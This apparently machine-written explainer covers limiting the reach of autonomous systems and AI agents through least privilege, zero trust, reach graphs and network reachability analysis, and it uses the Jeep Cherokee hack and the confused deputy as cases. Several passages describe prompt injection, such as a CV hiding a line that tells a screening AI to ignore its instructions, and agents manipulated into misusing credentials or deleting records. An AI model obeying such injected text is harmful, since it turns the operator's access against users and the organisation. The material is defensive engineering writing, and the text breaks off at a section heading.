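# Limiting what autonomous systems can reach: least-privilege connections, segmentation and blast-radius reduction between machines

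## What it means for one machine to reach another

An autonomous system is software or a device that chooses and carries out actions without a person approving each one. Examples include a script that restarts failed servers at night and a connected car that fetches and installs its own updates. An AI agent is an autonomous system driven by a language model. It acts by calling tools, which are functions or services such as a database query or an email sender. A resource is anything an autonomous system can read, change or command, such as a file, a service, a machine or another agent. Engineers who limit reach work on the connections between the system and its resources, not on the quality of its decisions, and they assume that some of those decisions will be bad.

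### One request, followed to the database

A company might run an agent that answers customers' questions about deliveries. When a customer asks where a parcel is, the agent calls a tool that looks up the order in a database on another machine. Four conditions must be met before an answer comes back.

1. **A network route.** The agent's machine turns the database's name into an address and sends packets towards it. The routers on the way need a path to that address, and no firewall may drop the packets. If one does, the agent usually hears nothing and gives up after a wait.
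2. **An open service.** Some program on the far machine has to be listening at the numbered port to which the packets go. PostgreSQL, a common database, listens on port 5432 unless someone changes it. If nothing is listening, the far machine normally refuses the connection at once.
3. **An accepted credential.** The database asks who is calling, and the caller has to present a password, certificate or token that the database recognises.
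4. **A permitted action.** The account behind the credential needs permission for this particular operation. An account with read permission alone can look up an order, but a deletion sent a second later over the same connection will fail.

Reach requires all four. People can easily check one and mistake it for the whole, because a network team usually manages the route and someone else manages the credential. The last two are also easy to confuse. *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), separates them into authentication and authorization. Authentication determines how certain the caller's identity is, and authorization determines whether the database should give that caller what it requests.

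The direct reach of a system *s* is the set of pairs of a resource *r* and an action *a* for which route(*s*, *r*), service(*r*), credential(*s*, *r*) and permission(*s*, *r*, *a*) are all true. Suppose the agent's machine has a route to 200 machines. Of these, 50 run a database that answers, 12 of those accept the agent's credential for reading, and 3 of the 12 also let it delete. The agent can therefore read 12 databases and delete from 3. If an administrator then replaces the credential with one that has full rights on all 50, the agent can delete from all 50 without any change to the network.

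That count applies only to a caller that logs in. An attacker who finds a flaw in the databases' login code needs only a route and an open service, so the 38 databases that rejected the original credential were still at some risk.

The count also leaves out what a system can reach indirectly. Direct reach covers the resources that a system can contact or use with no other system in between. Transitive reach adds whatever the system can affect through those resources. If the delivery agent is allowed to write to a folder from which a nightly script takes its instructions, the agent can influence whatever the script can access, even though it holds no credentials for those resources. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder put the problem as a question: "Is there any way that O'Hara could access file X?" Answering it requires checking whether O'Hara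 has access to the file, then whether he can change the list of who has access, then whether he can change who may change that list, and so on. They saw no conceptual reason to separate direct from indirect access, but conceded that the mechanics usually differ considerably.

### Attack surface, lateral movement and blast radius

A system's attack surface consists of the points at which an attacker can enter it, send it data or take data out. *An Approach to Measuring A System's Attack Surface* (Manadhata, Tan and colleagues, 2007) defines the surface precisely enough to measure, as a triple ⟨*M*, *C*, *I*⟩. *M* is the set of entry and exit points, meaning the code through which data comes in or goes out. *C* is the set of channels, such as the network sockets to which an attacker can connect. *I* is the set of untrusted data items, meaning files, cookies, database records and other persistent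 data that both the system and the attacker can access. A web server's entry points include the code that answers visitors, the code that reads its configuration files and the code that receives results from another server, so a reply to the system's own request is also a way in.

Counting the items would mislead, because some are worth far more to an attacker than others. Manadhata and colleagues therefore give each item a ratio of damage potential to effort, and add up the ratios separately for *M*, *C* and *I*. With invented scores, code that runs with full administrator rights (damage 5) and that anyone may call (effort 1) contributes 5. The same code with ordinary rights (damage 3), open only to logged-in users (effort 3), contributes 1. They tried the method on two mail servers and two file-transfer servers, and checked its steps against a survey of twenty system administrators and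 two years of Microsoft security bulletins. The result is useful for little besides comparing similar systems. A large attack surface does not imply many flaws, and the figures are underestimates because no available tool could trace all the indirect entry points. Two of the four, Manadhata and Wing, later published a journal article on the subject, *An Attack Surface Metric* (2011). Their definition concerns ways into a system, whereas reach concerns ways out of it, so the claim that reach is the attack surface of an autonomous system depends on connecting the two.

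In lateral movement, an intruder who has compromised one machine or account goes on to others inside the same organisation. The intruder must meet the four conditions again at each step, using the routes and credentials of the machine just compromised. Many of those credentials belong to machine identities, which software or devices hold and prove with a key, certificate or token. The delivery agent's database account is an example. Anyone who copies its key can act as the agent until the key expires or someone cancels it. NIST's guide applies the same access rules to "non-person entities" as to human users.

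The blast radius is the set of resources that one mistake or compromise can affect before something independent stops it. Unlike reach, it depends on how long the failure continues. Suppose an agent that can delete any of 100,000 customer records misreads an instruction and starts deleting 20 a second, and a separate monitor stops it after ten minutes. The agent's reach was 100,000 records, and the blast radius of that mistake was 12,000. Without the monitor, the agent would have deleted all 100,000 within an hour and a half.

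### Tool servers and prompt injection

Many agents get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format for connecting AI applications to outside systems. Anthropic, an AI company, introduced it in 2024, according to the Agentic AI Foundation. The specification, Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), defines three roles: host, client and server. The host is the application that the user runs. It keeps the whole conversation, decides which connections to allow, and creates clients, each of which connects to exactly one server. The server offers tools and may run on the same machine or remotely over the internet. A call is a short message containing a method, the name of a tool and some arguments. The example in the release notes calls a tool named "search" to look for "otters". The project behind the protocol, Model Context Protocol (2026), reported close to half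 a billion downloads a month of its main software kits when it released the July 2026 version, though downloads include automated rebuilds as well as new users.

The server extends the agent's reach because it does the work over its own connections. A server that offers database queries has its own route to the database and often its own credential, so the four conditions apply once between the agent's application and the server and again between the server and the database. An agent with no database password can still read the database if the server will read it on request. Under the specification, a server should not be able to read the whole conversation or see into other servers, and the host has to enforce this. In practice, this isolation is incomplete. The Coalition for Secure AI (2026) counted several critical vulnerabilities in MCP and agent deployments, as well as data leaks that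 had already happened.

Prompt injection is text placed in an agent's input that makes it follow instructions from someone other than its user. The Record, a news outlet, gives the example of a job candidate who hides a line in a CV telling the screening system to ignore its instructions and approve the application. The name recalls SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending commands and data separately, but a language model doesn't separate them, which is the central point of *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, guidance from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). The model only predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far, so the attack may never be fully preventable, according to a statement in ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing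 AI prompt injection risks*. The centre prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy", a program with real authority that an outsider can trick into using it on the outsider's behalf. Filters and training may make attacks succeed less often. The centre also wants organisations to control which internal systems an AI component can access and what it can trigger there, SecurityBrief UK reported. Security Boulevard's *Prompt Injection Can't Be Fully Mitigated, NCSC Says Reduce Impact Instead* (2025) describes the aim as limiting the blast radius when an injection succeeds.

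### From least privilege to zero trust

The central rule is least privilege, the half-century-old principle that every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Saltzer and Schroeder proposed it for computers that many people shared. At the time, some of the most widely used commercial systems did nothing to stop a determined user from reading everything. Nobody knew how to build a large system without flaws, so they offered eight design principles, including least privilege, to make flaws fewer and less serious. Their main reason for least privilege is that it limits the damage from an accident or error. It also leaves fewer programs to examine after a misuse, and designers can use it to decide where to put barriers.

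Two of Saltzer and Schroeder's other principles make least privilege workable. The first is that the system should refuse access unless a rule permits it. An allowlist, which names the permitted destinations and refuses all others, follows this principle. Saltzer and Schroeder argue for it on the practical ground that when a rule that grants access has a mistake in it, someone who is locked out soon complains, whereas a mistake in a rule that forbids access lets people through and may go unnoticed. The second is that the system should check every access to every object, and that designers should treat shortcuts that remember an earlier answer with some suspicion. Saltzer and Schroeder meant their principles as warnings rather than absolute rules.

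On company networks, a firewall guarded the boundary with the internet, and a user or machine inside it could usually open connections to many resources. Two of the four conditions, a route and an open service, were therefore almost always met inside the boundary. Ward and Beyer (2014) wrote in *BeyondCorp* that an attacker who breaches the perimeter has fairly easy access to Google's internal network. Mobile devices and cloud services were also making it harder to say where the perimeter ran. Google responded by removing its need for a privileged internal network and moving its company applications to the internet. In a later article on the programme, Osborn, McWilliams and colleagues, in *BeyondCorp*, explain that Google treats both internal and external networks as untrusted and decides on access based on the device, its state and its user.

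Rose and colleagues trace zero trust to US Defense Department work on securing individual transactions and to the Jericho Forum, a group of corporate security chiefs who argued from 2004 against trusting connections based on their network location. John Kindervag, then at the research firm Forrester, later coined the name. In NIST's version, neither a request's location nor the device's ownership is grounds for trust, and access to one resource does not grant access to another. An enforcement point, a component between the caller and the resource, allows or refuses each connection.

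The guide compares perimeter defence to an airport, where passengers pass through one checkpoint into a departure area and everyone inside is trusted. Zero trust moves the checkpoints closer to the gates so that each trusted area is small, and dividing the network is one way to do this. According to the guide, few organisations will move entirely to zero trust, and most will use a mixture of zero trust and perimeter defence.

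### What autonomy changes

An administrator can usually list an ordinary program's connections in advance, because a programmer wrote them into the code. An agent chooses its connections while it runs. The Model Context Protocol's draft page on tools describes them as "model-controlled", meaning that the model can discover and call tools on its own, based on the context and the user's request. Under the protocol, the list of tools a server offers may also change over time. An administrator therefore cannot infer the limits of next month's connections from a log of last month's. The page says a person should always be able to refuse a call, but "should" in a specification is a recommendation, and the protocol requires no particular form of interaction.

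Programs also act faster than people. The agent above deleted 12,000 records in ten minutes. A clerk with the same permission, making the same mistake at one record a minute, would have deleted ten in that time, and a colleague might well have noticed by then. Permissions written for people implicitly depend on that slowness, so they have a much wider effect when a program inherits them.

An agent may also act on text that strangers wrote. The delivery agent reads customers' messages and holds a credential for the orders database, so anyone who can send it a message may be able to influence how it uses that credential, without stealing it. None of the four conditions prevents this, because the agent's request takes the usual route to the right service, with a valid credential and for a permitted action.

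Autonomous systems have these traits to different degrees. A nightly script has fixed connections and follows no instructions in prose, and it is dangerous mostly because it repeats mistakes quickly. A connected car takes instructions from its maker's update servers, so much of its risk comes from whoever can get into those servers.

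## The argument that reach sets the limit of harm

An agent that reads strangers' messages and holds a valid credential will sometimes misuse that credential. Its operator can try to improve the agent's behaviour or limit what the agent can affect. This section presents the argument for setting the limits first.

1. An autonomous system can harm something only if a path leads from the system to it.
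2. Nobody can predict well whether a model will misbehave or whether someone will manipulate it.
3. People can list the paths and cut those that the system does not need.
4. An organisation should therefore limit reach first, and depend on the model's good behaviour only for what remains.

The claim that harm needs a path is true almost by definition, provided that "path" covers every way of having an effect, including an email to a person. The claim about prediction can hold even if models rarely misbehave. Suppose a model follows an attacker's instructions in one in 10,000 messages. If it reads 1,500 messages a day, this happens about once a week, but a test with 1,000 messages has a 90% chance of missing it.

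Listing and cutting paths is ordinary engineering, but organisations are worse at it than the argument assumes. Help Net Security's *AI deployments are stretching enterprise security to its limits* reports a 2026 survey of heads of security and technology by NetFoundry, a network-security company. Nearly all of them lacked visibility into their AI deployments, and more than a third struggled to monitor what their agents did. More than half said that network changes added one to two weeks to an AI deployment.

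### Who makes the argument

NetFoundry, which sells products that restrict reachability, makes this argument in the strongest terms. When it launched two products for AI systems in June 2026, NetFoundry (2026) called reachability "the fundamental security problem of the AI era". The products hide tool servers and language models from any caller that has not proved its identity, an approach the company has trademarked as "Identity-First Reachability". Philip Griffiths, its head of strategic sales, wrote a longer version of the argument, *AI-Speed Risk Requires Identity-Defined Reachability*, for the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. Griffiths (2026) accepts that patching remains essential, but wants most services to be unreachable until a policy lets a particular caller connect. The alliance takes a similar view in its *Deep Dive into the Software-Defined Perimeter SDP Guide v3*,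 which describes reachability itself as part of the attack surface.

The idea is much older than the products. It underlies Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of least privilege and, more recently, the NCSC's advice on prompt injection. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, writes that blast radius follows from what an agent can actually do, and that a warning in its prompt does not remove any of those abilities.

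NetFoundry's commercial interest matters more for its numerical claims. In its *Company Overview* (2026), it promises to reduce the external attack surface "by up to 99.99%". That figure is a best case, and it measures ways in from outside rather than harm. Attackers "only need one reachable path", as the same document notes, so a company that went from 10,000 exposed services to one would achieve the full reduction and could still lose all its customer records through the remaining service.

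### An upper bound, but a poor measure of risk

The claim that "reach defines the risk" is sound if it means that reach is an upper bound on harm, but not if it means that reach measures how much risk there is.

Let *T*(*s*) be the transitive reach of a system *s*, and let *L*(*r*) be the loss from misuse of a resource *r*. Then

harm(*s*) ≤ Σ *L*(*r*), summed over every *r* in *T*(*s*).

This holds because *s* cannot affect anything outside *T*(*s*). The hard part is working out *T*(*s*), which the next section covers. Someone who misses a path gets a bound that is too low, and the mistake does not show up in the arithmetic.

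Risk also depends on likelihood. The usual measure is expected loss,

expected loss = Σ *p*(*r*) × *L*(*r*),

where *p*(*r*) is the probability, over a year for instance, that someone or something reaches *r* through the system and misuses it. With invented figures for the delivery agent, the sum might look like this:

| Resource | Chance of misuse in a year | Loss if misused | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
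| Order records | 2% | $200,000 | $4,000 |
| Refund tool | 5% | $50,000 | $2,500 |
| Test database | 20% | $1,000 | $200 |
| Total | | $251,000 | $6,700 |

Disconnecting the test database removes a third of the resources but only 3% of the expected loss. Connecting the agent to a payroll system, with a possible loss of $10 million and a one-in-a-thousand chance of misuse, adds $10,000 to the expected loss and more than doubles it. The two changes would be equal and opposite if measured by the number of connections.

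Expected losses add up in this way even if a single attack causes several of them, so the formula doesn't require the events to be independent. However, it doesn't distinguish three small accidents in three separate years from one injected message that costs $251,000 in an afternoon. A firm that could not survive losing that much at once also needs to look at the upper bound.

If nobody can predict well whether a model will misbehave, the probabilities in the table are guesses, and so is the expected loss, which is awkward for supporters of the argument. The upper bound is useful because it doesn't depend on probabilities. An operator who distrusts the guesses can still rank the resources by possible loss and start by removing access to the highest-ranked ones that the agent doesn't need.

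### Permission and authority

An agent's list of permissions understates its reach. Mark Miller's 2006 thesis, *Robust Composition*, distinguishes permission from authority. A program's permissions are the actions it may perform on the things it can access directly. Its authority covers all the effects it can cause, including those it causes by getting other programs to act. In Miller's example, Alice may write to a computer's password file. Bob may not, but he may talk to Alice, and she writes whatever he asks her to. Bob therefore has authority over the file without permission to write to it.

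Mark Miller compares several ways of finding out whether Bob could ever affect the file:

- Current permissions take no effort to look up, but they are unsafe as an answer because they leave out Alice.
- Bob's eventual authority is the right answer, but nobody can calculate it in general, because it depends on what every program along the way will do.
- A bound based on topology assumes that any program may do anything its permissions allow. It is easy to calculate and never misses a path, but it rules out many arrangements that are in fact harmless.
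- A bound based on behaviour also takes account of what some trusted programs will and won't do. It remains safe as long as those programs behave as expected, and it is narrower.

If Alice is a simple program that changes only the caller's own password, Bob's reach is the whole file under the topological bound and one line of it under the behavioural bound. For an AI agent, the trusted program has to be something other than the model, because an engineer can read a short database procedure and verify that it returns one order at a time, but can't verify anything comparable about a language model.

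The topological bound depends on a property that Miller and Shapiro, in *Paradigm Regained*, summarise as "only connectivity begets connectivity". In the kind of system they describe, a program can gain access to something only by creating it or by receiving access from another program that already has it. Two groups of programs with no connection between them can never acquire one, because no program has access to both groups. Miller and Shapiro leave out covert channels, such as a program signalling to another by varying how busy it keeps the processor, so the bound covers only effects that travel through the system's recognised connections.

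They also point out that "least privilege" could mean least permission or least authority, and that the two differ enormously. Bob already has the least permission possible over the password file. Mark Miller defined the two terms informally. *Permission and Authority Revisited* (Drossopoulou, Noble et al., 2016), which he co-authored, proposed formal definitions for a small programming language.

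### The compiler that overwrote the bills

In *The Confused Deputy*, Hardy tells what he calls "a nearly true story" about a program that did not track whose authority it was using. It happened at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Semgrep's *Security Like It's 1977* (2026), which applies the story to AI agents, dates it to 1977.

Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates code, in a directory called SYSX. Anyone who ran the compiler could name a file to receive debugging output. The company also wanted statistics on how customers used the programming language, so it gave the compiler a licence to write files in SYSX, where the statistics file was. SYSX also held the billing file. A user learned that file's name and told the compiler to send the debugging output there. The operating system allowed this because the compiler had a licence for the directory, and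 the compiler overwrote the billing information.

The user had no permission to write to the billing file, but the compiler did, and it took the file's name from the user. Hardy attributes the failure to the compiler acting for two parties, with some authority from each and no way to specify which authority to use for which file. The code that wrote the output was correct when it was written. It became wrong when someone granted the licence, a change made elsewhere and for a good reason.

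The obvious repairs failed. The compiler could not refuse all writes to SYSX, because some users might have a right to write there, and checking for the billing file's name would have left the other sensitive files exposed. Tymshare added a system call that let a program switch between its two authorities, but some programs needed more than two. The rule for opening a file eventually contained fourteen "and"s and "or"s.

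Hardy preferred capabilities, which are references that both identify a thing and carry the right to use it. The compiler would hold one capability for the statistics file, and the user would give it another for the output. A user with no right to the billing file would have no capability to give, and the file's name alone would not grant access.

Miller and Shapiro find the same contrast in two Unix commands that copy a file. With `cp foo.txt bar.txt`, `cp` receives two names and has to open the files itself, so it needs access to every file the user might have named. With `cat < foo.txt > bar.txt`, the user's shell opens the two files and passes them to `cat`, which needs no other file access.

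An AI agent is in the same position as the compiler whenever it combines its operator's credential with a stranger's text, which is why the NCSC uses the term "confusable deputy". An estimate of the reach of someone who can only send the agent a message must therefore include whatever the agent's credentials allow.

### The Jeep that any phone on the network could contact

A 2015 attack on a car showed how far direct permissions can understate reach, and how quickly one cut can reduce it. *Remote Exploitation of an Unaltered Passenger Vehicle* (Valasek and Miller, 2015) describes taking control of an unmodified 2014 Jeep Cherokee. (This is Charlie Miller, not Mark Miller.) The car's entertainment unit ran a messaging service for its internal programs. The service listened on port 6667 without requiring a password, and one of its functions, "execute", ran any command it received. Anyone with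 a network route to the port therefore needed nothing else to run commands on the unit.

That route had a range of about 32 metres over the car's own Wi-Fi. The researchers expected Sprint, the mobile carrier, to block traffic between two customers' devices, so they bought miniature home cell towers to get around this, but Sprint did not block the traffic. Any Sprint device in the United States could contact any other. Valasek, in Pittsburgh, connected to the open port of a Jeep in St Louis, which an ordinary computer on the internet could not have done.

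One scan of the carrier's network found 2,695 vehicles, with only 21 duplicates. The researchers inferred a large population from so few repeats and estimated that 292,000 to 471,000 vehicles were vulnerable. The estimate was too low, since the recall covered 1.4 million. They also saw that an infected car could search for others and infect them.

The entertainment unit's main chip could not send messages directly to the brakes or the steering. A second chip could, and the main chip could install new software on it. By replacing the second chip's software this way, the researchers were able to disable the brakes and turn the wheel at low speed. In Mark Miller's terms, the main chip had the authority to command the brakes but not the permission.

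The carmaker knew about the exposed service months before Valasek and Charlie Miller told it that the service was accessible over the mobile network. FCA US (2015), Fiat Chrysler's American company, told the regulator that an outside tester had found the open port in January 2014. Valasek and Miller reported the service in October 2014 but did not tell the company about the mobile network access until May 2015.

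On 16 July 2015 FCA US released new software, which an owner or a dealer had to install in each car. According to FCA US, Sprint tested a block on traffic to the port in one market on 22 July and extended it to the whole country the next day, though the researchers give 24 July for the nationwide block. The block required no action from owners, who lost no services. FCA US's *Statement* (2015) announced the recall on 24 July.

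The recall took much longer to reach the cars. *Recall Quarterly Report 15V-461* (2017), from the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, lists 537,305 of 1,416,376 vehicles (38%) as remedied in the October 2015 report. The share rose to 80% in July 2016 and 98.6% in July 2017. If the recall had been the only remedy, more than 870,000 cars would still have been reachable from any Sprint phone in October 2015.

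The block left short-range attacks possible, over Wi-Fi or through a miniature cell tower near the car. The recall was still necessary for that reason, according to *Motor Vehicles Increasingly Vulnerable to Remote Exploits*, a joint notice by the FBI and NHTSA. NHTSA closed its investigation in January 2016, concluding in its *ODI Resume* (2016) that the carrier's and the carmaker's remedies appeared to have removed the vulnerabilities that allowed remote control. It found no confirmed case of hacking.

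The software fix also worked at least partly by cutting reach. The researchers scanned a car before and after the update and found that eight ports had stopped responding. The carrier could cut reach in one network, while the carmaker had to do it in 1.4 million cars. Conditions were also unusually favourable for the carrier's block, because one company carried all the long-range traffic and no customer needed the port.

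The case also shows that risk can change while reach stays the same. A Sprint phone could presumably contact an affected Jeep as easily in January 2015 as in July. NHTSA judged the danger unreasonable in July because, according to the joint notice, an attacker could manipulate critical controls, a huge number of vehicles were exposed, and the researchers' upcoming publication had made exploitation likely. These reasons match the terms of the expected-loss formula, and only the likelihood had changed much since January.

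### Most reachable services are not exploitable

Security teams with thousands of open services may object that few of those services have an exploitable flaw, so closing the rest takes effort and prevents no harm.

An attacker's chance of finding a way in depends on how many services it can reach. If each reachable service independently has a probability *q* of containing a usable flaw, the probability that at least one of *n* services does is 1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*. With *q* at one in a thousand, an attacker who can contact 200 services has an 18% chance of finding a way in, and one who can contact 12 has a 1.2% chance. If better tools raise *q* to one in a hundred, those chances become 87% and 11%. Services that run the same software, as the Jeeps did, are not independent, because they share the same flaws.

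Evidence from 2026 suggests that *q* is rising, or at least that attackers now find and use flaws sooner. Help Net Security reports that the time between a flaw's disclosure and its exploitation has fallen from months to hours. Organisations take a median of 43 days to patch flaws that attackers are known to exploit. If an exploit appears on the second day, a typical organisation remains exposed for about six weeks, and patching twice as fast would still leave it exposed for about three. Removing the route to the service protects it for the whole period.

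Griffiths adds that Mythos, an Anthropic model, reportedly found weaknesses quickly across highly sensitive US government systems during a controlled evaluation by officials. He cautions that finding a flaw quickly is not always the same as exploiting it. He also cites an Anthropic analysis of attackers who already use AI after breaking in, to discover accounts, gain higher privileges and move to other machines. This is more relevant to the argument than finding flaws, because attackers moving through a network need another reachable machine at each step. Griffiths reports both findings second-hand, and his employer benefits if readers are alarmed.

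Verizon's 2026 breach report, which Griffiths cites, found that exploited flaws were the most common way into an organisation, accounting for 31% of breaches. NetFoundry's chief executive presents this as proof that attackers go after what they can reach. The other 69% of breaches began some other way. Hiding vulnerable services would not have prevented the first entry in those cases, although tighter limits might have reduced what the intruder could do afterwards.

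The reply also doesn't cover services that have to be public, such as a shop's website. Griffiths concedes that these need hardening and fast patching, and aims his proposal at internal tools and partner systems that became widely reachable because it was convenient at the time. The US cybersecurity agency CISA combines the two approaches in its directive 26-04, which, as he describes it, treats public exposure as one factor in how urgently an agency must patch.

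### Permitted access is enough for harm

A system can cause harm without exploiting a flaw or using access it was denied. Miller and Shapiro use the card game Solitaire as an example. On an ordinary computer, the game runs with all of its user's authority, so it could search the user's email and sell what it finds without breaking any rule of the operating system.

Solitaire is an easy case for the argument, because a card game doesn't need email and an operator can remove the access. An agent that issues refunds is a harder case. Suppose its work requires it to issue about 400 refunds on a busy day, each of up to $50. Someone who manipulates it can take about $20,000 a day without exceeding any limit. Removing the agent's other access would not reduce this figure, because the theft uses access that the work requires. To reduce the possible damage further, the operator has to depend on the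 agent's behaviour, on checks of individual actions, or on limits to their number and speed.

When permitted steps combine, the harm they allow is hard to see. In Griffiths's example, an agent may log in correctly to a tool, the tool to an interface and the interface to a data service, and together these valid steps may produce a result that nobody meant to allow. He recommends guidance from OWASP, a software-security organisation, under which designers classify actions by whether they can be undone. The most serious action in a chain then determines the rules for the whole chain. The classification has to come from the designers or a trusted system, because an attacker could persuade the agent to label an irreversible action as harmless.

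Even when an agent does harm within its permissions, limits on its reach can make that harm recoverable. Jarmak discusses an incident in which the same failure could reach both a database and the data needed to restore it. An agent that maintains a database may need permission to delete records, but it rarely needs access to the backups. If it can't reach them, a bad deletion can still happen, but the records can be restored with a few hours' work instead of being lost permanently.

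### People can be persuaded to act for the system

An agent with no route to the payment system can still message a clerk who has one. If the agent, or whoever is manipulating it, writes persuasively enough, the clerk makes the payment, and no firewall or credential check will detect anything unusual.

Mark Miller's definitions cover paths that run through people if Alice can be a person. Bob gains authority over the file once Alice agrees to write what he asks, whether she is a program or a clerk. Counting people as paths therefore keeps the upper bound sound but makes it very loose. An agent that can email the finance department has transitive reach to the company's bank account, and one that can email the public has transitive reach to almost anything, so the bound no longer helps anyone decide what to cut.

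The bound becomes useful again only if we assume something about how people behave, and such assumptions are less reliable than those about a short program. Suppose a clerk complies with 5% of deceptive requests. An agent that may send a hundred of them will almost certainly succeed at least once (99.4%). If each payment needs approval from two clerks who judge independently, the chance of success falls to 0.25% per request and 22% over a hundred requests. Restricting the agent to three requests lowers that 22% to below 1%, so limiting whom the agent may contact, and how often, does more here than adding the second clerk alone. Real clerks are less independent than this, since a message good enough to deceive one will often deceive the other.

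The Jeep recall opened a path of this kind. FCA US mailed owners a USB drive with the new software, and the FBI warned that criminals could mail malicious drives to people who were expecting one. Owners didn't have to do anything for Sprint's block to take effect, so it gave criminals no procedure to imitate.

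## Working out what a system can reach

The upper bound on harm is only as accurate as the list of resources it is based on, and usually no single team has the whole list. Sometimes only the person who set up an agent knows which tools it has. Someone has to collect this information from several teams, combine it into a graph and compute what the system can reach.

### Five kinds of path

A checklist in Zentera's *AI Agent Blast Radius* names five kinds of path by which an agent can affect something. Zentera sells software that isolates agents, but the checklist doesn't require it.

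- Network routes: every address and port that the agent's machine can contact.
- Tools: every tool the agent can call, and everything that tool's server can touch. A tool with broad access amounts to another network route.
- Credentials: every key, token or password on the agent's machine that works somewhere else. Blocking the agent's connections does not make a copied key harmless.
- Shared storage: every service that the agent can write to and another system reads, such as a ticket system, a chat channel or a file store.
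- Other agents: every agent it can call, plus everything those agents can reach.

Shared storage is easy to overlook because the systems using it don't connect to each other directly. Zentera suggests a test for any service that two projects can reach. The service passes if it sits inside a boundary where someone governs and inspects its use, or if every exchange between the projects goes through a governed broker, a narrow inspected interface or a person's approval. Otherwise it counts as a bridge between the projects, even if the network diagram shows no connection. The company claims that ticket systems, chat platforms and file stores fail in most first assessments. It gives no figures and profits from such failures, but the claim is plausible because these services exist to let separate groups exchange data.

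The checklist leaves out people. If the agent is allowed to email a clerk, an engineer can add the clerk to the diagram as another resource, with arrows to whatever the clerk controls.

### The invoice agent as a graph

In a directed graph of reach, an arrow from X to Y means that whoever controls X can read, change or command Y. For example, an agent that processes a company's invoices can use a mailbox, a ledger and a ticket system, so it has an arrow to each. A support agent reads every new ticket and may follow instructions hidden in one, so an arrow leads from the ticket system to the support agent. The support agent can use a customer database and the web. A key saved in the ledger's settings opens a secrets store, which holds the passwords for the payment system and the backups.

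Breadth-first search finds everything reachable from the invoice agent. It starts with a queue that contains only the agent. At each step it removes the first item, follows every arrow out of that item, and adds any resource it has not reached before to the queue. It stops when the queue is empty.

| Arrows from the agent | New resources | Total reached |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mailbox, ledger, ticket system | 3 |
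| 2 | Support agent, secrets store | 5 |
| 3 | Customer database, web, payments, backups | 9 |

Direct reach is 3 and transitive reach is 9. The search examines each arrow once, so it takes well under a second even on a graph with a million arrows. If it also records which resource led to each new one, it can print the whole path to the payment system, and an engineer can check each arrow.

The arrows in the graph depend on permissions. If the invoice agent can read tickets but not write them, it can reach the ticket system but can't influence the support agent through tickets. A careful graph therefore has separate points for reading and writing tickets.

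The search treats every arrow as certain to work. Suppose instead that, once someone controls the invoice agent, the link from the tickets to the support agent works with probability 0.3, because the support agent usually ignores planted instructions. The link from the ledger to the secrets store works with probability 0.05, because the key has probably expired. All the other links always work. Each of the two uncertain links leads to three resources, so the expected number reached is

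3 + (0.3 × 3) + (0.05 × 3) = 4.05.

The company has time to cut one of them this month. The customer database is worth $1 million, payments and backups together are worth $10 million, and the other resources are worth little. Applying the expected-loss formula from the previous section gives this comparison:

| Change | Most resources reachable | Expected number reached | Expected loss removed |
|---|---|---|---|
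| None | 9 | 4.05 | |
| Cut the ticket link | 6 | 3.15 | $300,000 |
| Cut the ledger link | 6 | 3.90 | $500,000 |

The two cuts leave the same maximum number of reachable resources, but cutting the ticket link leaves a lower expected number. Cutting the ledger link saves more money, and the company should do that first if it trusts its estimates. The estimates can be rough, because cutting the ledger link saves more as long as the chance that its key still works is above 3%. Somebody can try the key to see whether it works.

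These calculations are simple because only one path leads to each resource. If a second, independent path to the payment system worked with probability 0.1, the chance of reaching it would be 1 − (0.95 × 0.9) = 14.5%, and cutting the ledger link would reduce that only to 10%.

### Computing routes from configuration files

The network arrows are the hardest to draw by hand, because a route depends on every router and filter along the way. Network staff usually test a route with `ping` or `traceroute`, but these test only the packets they send, along the path the routers are using at the time. In *On Static Reachability Analysis of IP Networks*, Xie, Greenberg and colleagues worked out how to compute reachability from the routers' configuration files without sending any packets.

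They label each link with the set of packets it will carry. A path carries only the packets that all its links carry, so its set is the intersection of theirs. Two points can exchange any packet that at least one path carries, so the sets for different paths form a union:

reach(*a*, *b*) = ⋃ over paths from *a* to *b* of ⋂ over links on the path of carried(*link*).

If one link carries everything except port 1433 and the next carries only ports 443 and 1433, the path carries only port 443. Adding a second path that carries port 1433 makes both ports reachable. Computing the reachable ports for every pair of routers is a version of transitive closure, a standard problem solvable in polynomial time.

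The same calculation can include routing. A router with no route to a group of addresses drops packets sent there, so Xie and colleagues treat the missing route as a filter rule. They define an upper and a lower bound on what the network may carry, because routes change when links fail. Someone limiting reach needs the upper bound, since it includes paths that open only during a failure. In their example, a company with two sales offices allows only the accounting computers to contact the database servers at head office. Before the operators install two planned backup links, the analysis can catch a design error that would break this policy.

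In a survey of 31 working networks, 27 belonged to enterprises, and 10 of those had packet filters on internal links. In the other 17 enterprise networks, any internal limits had to come from routing or from the machines themselves.

Some equipment also rewrites packets on the way, for example by replacing a private address with a public one. Xie and colleagues extended their method to such changes, but only for ordinary internet traffic. Kazemian, Varghese and McKeown, in *Header Space Analysis*, removed that restriction by ignoring what the parts of a packet header mean. They treated the header as a string of *L* bits, which is a point in the space {0,1}^*L*. A string with wildcards, such as 1100xxxx, describes a region of that space.

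The software treats each router or firewall as a function that turns one region into another. To find out whether machine *a* can contact machine *b*, it starts with all possible headers at *a*, applies the function of each box along each path, and checks whether any headers remain at *b*. If any do, it can run the functions backwards to find which packets *a* would have to send. Most of the work consists of intersecting regions bit by bit. The regions 11000xxx and xx00010x overlap in 1100010x, while 1100xxxx and 111001xx don't overlap because their third bits differ.

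On Stanford University's backbone network, Kazemian and colleagues checked reachability between two subnets in 13 seconds and found all forwarding loops in under ten minutes. A network that changes every few minutes needs faster checks. NetPlumber, a later tool by Kazemian, Chang and colleagues, records which rules depend on which others, so it can check a change without analysing the whole network again.

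### Amazon's Tiros

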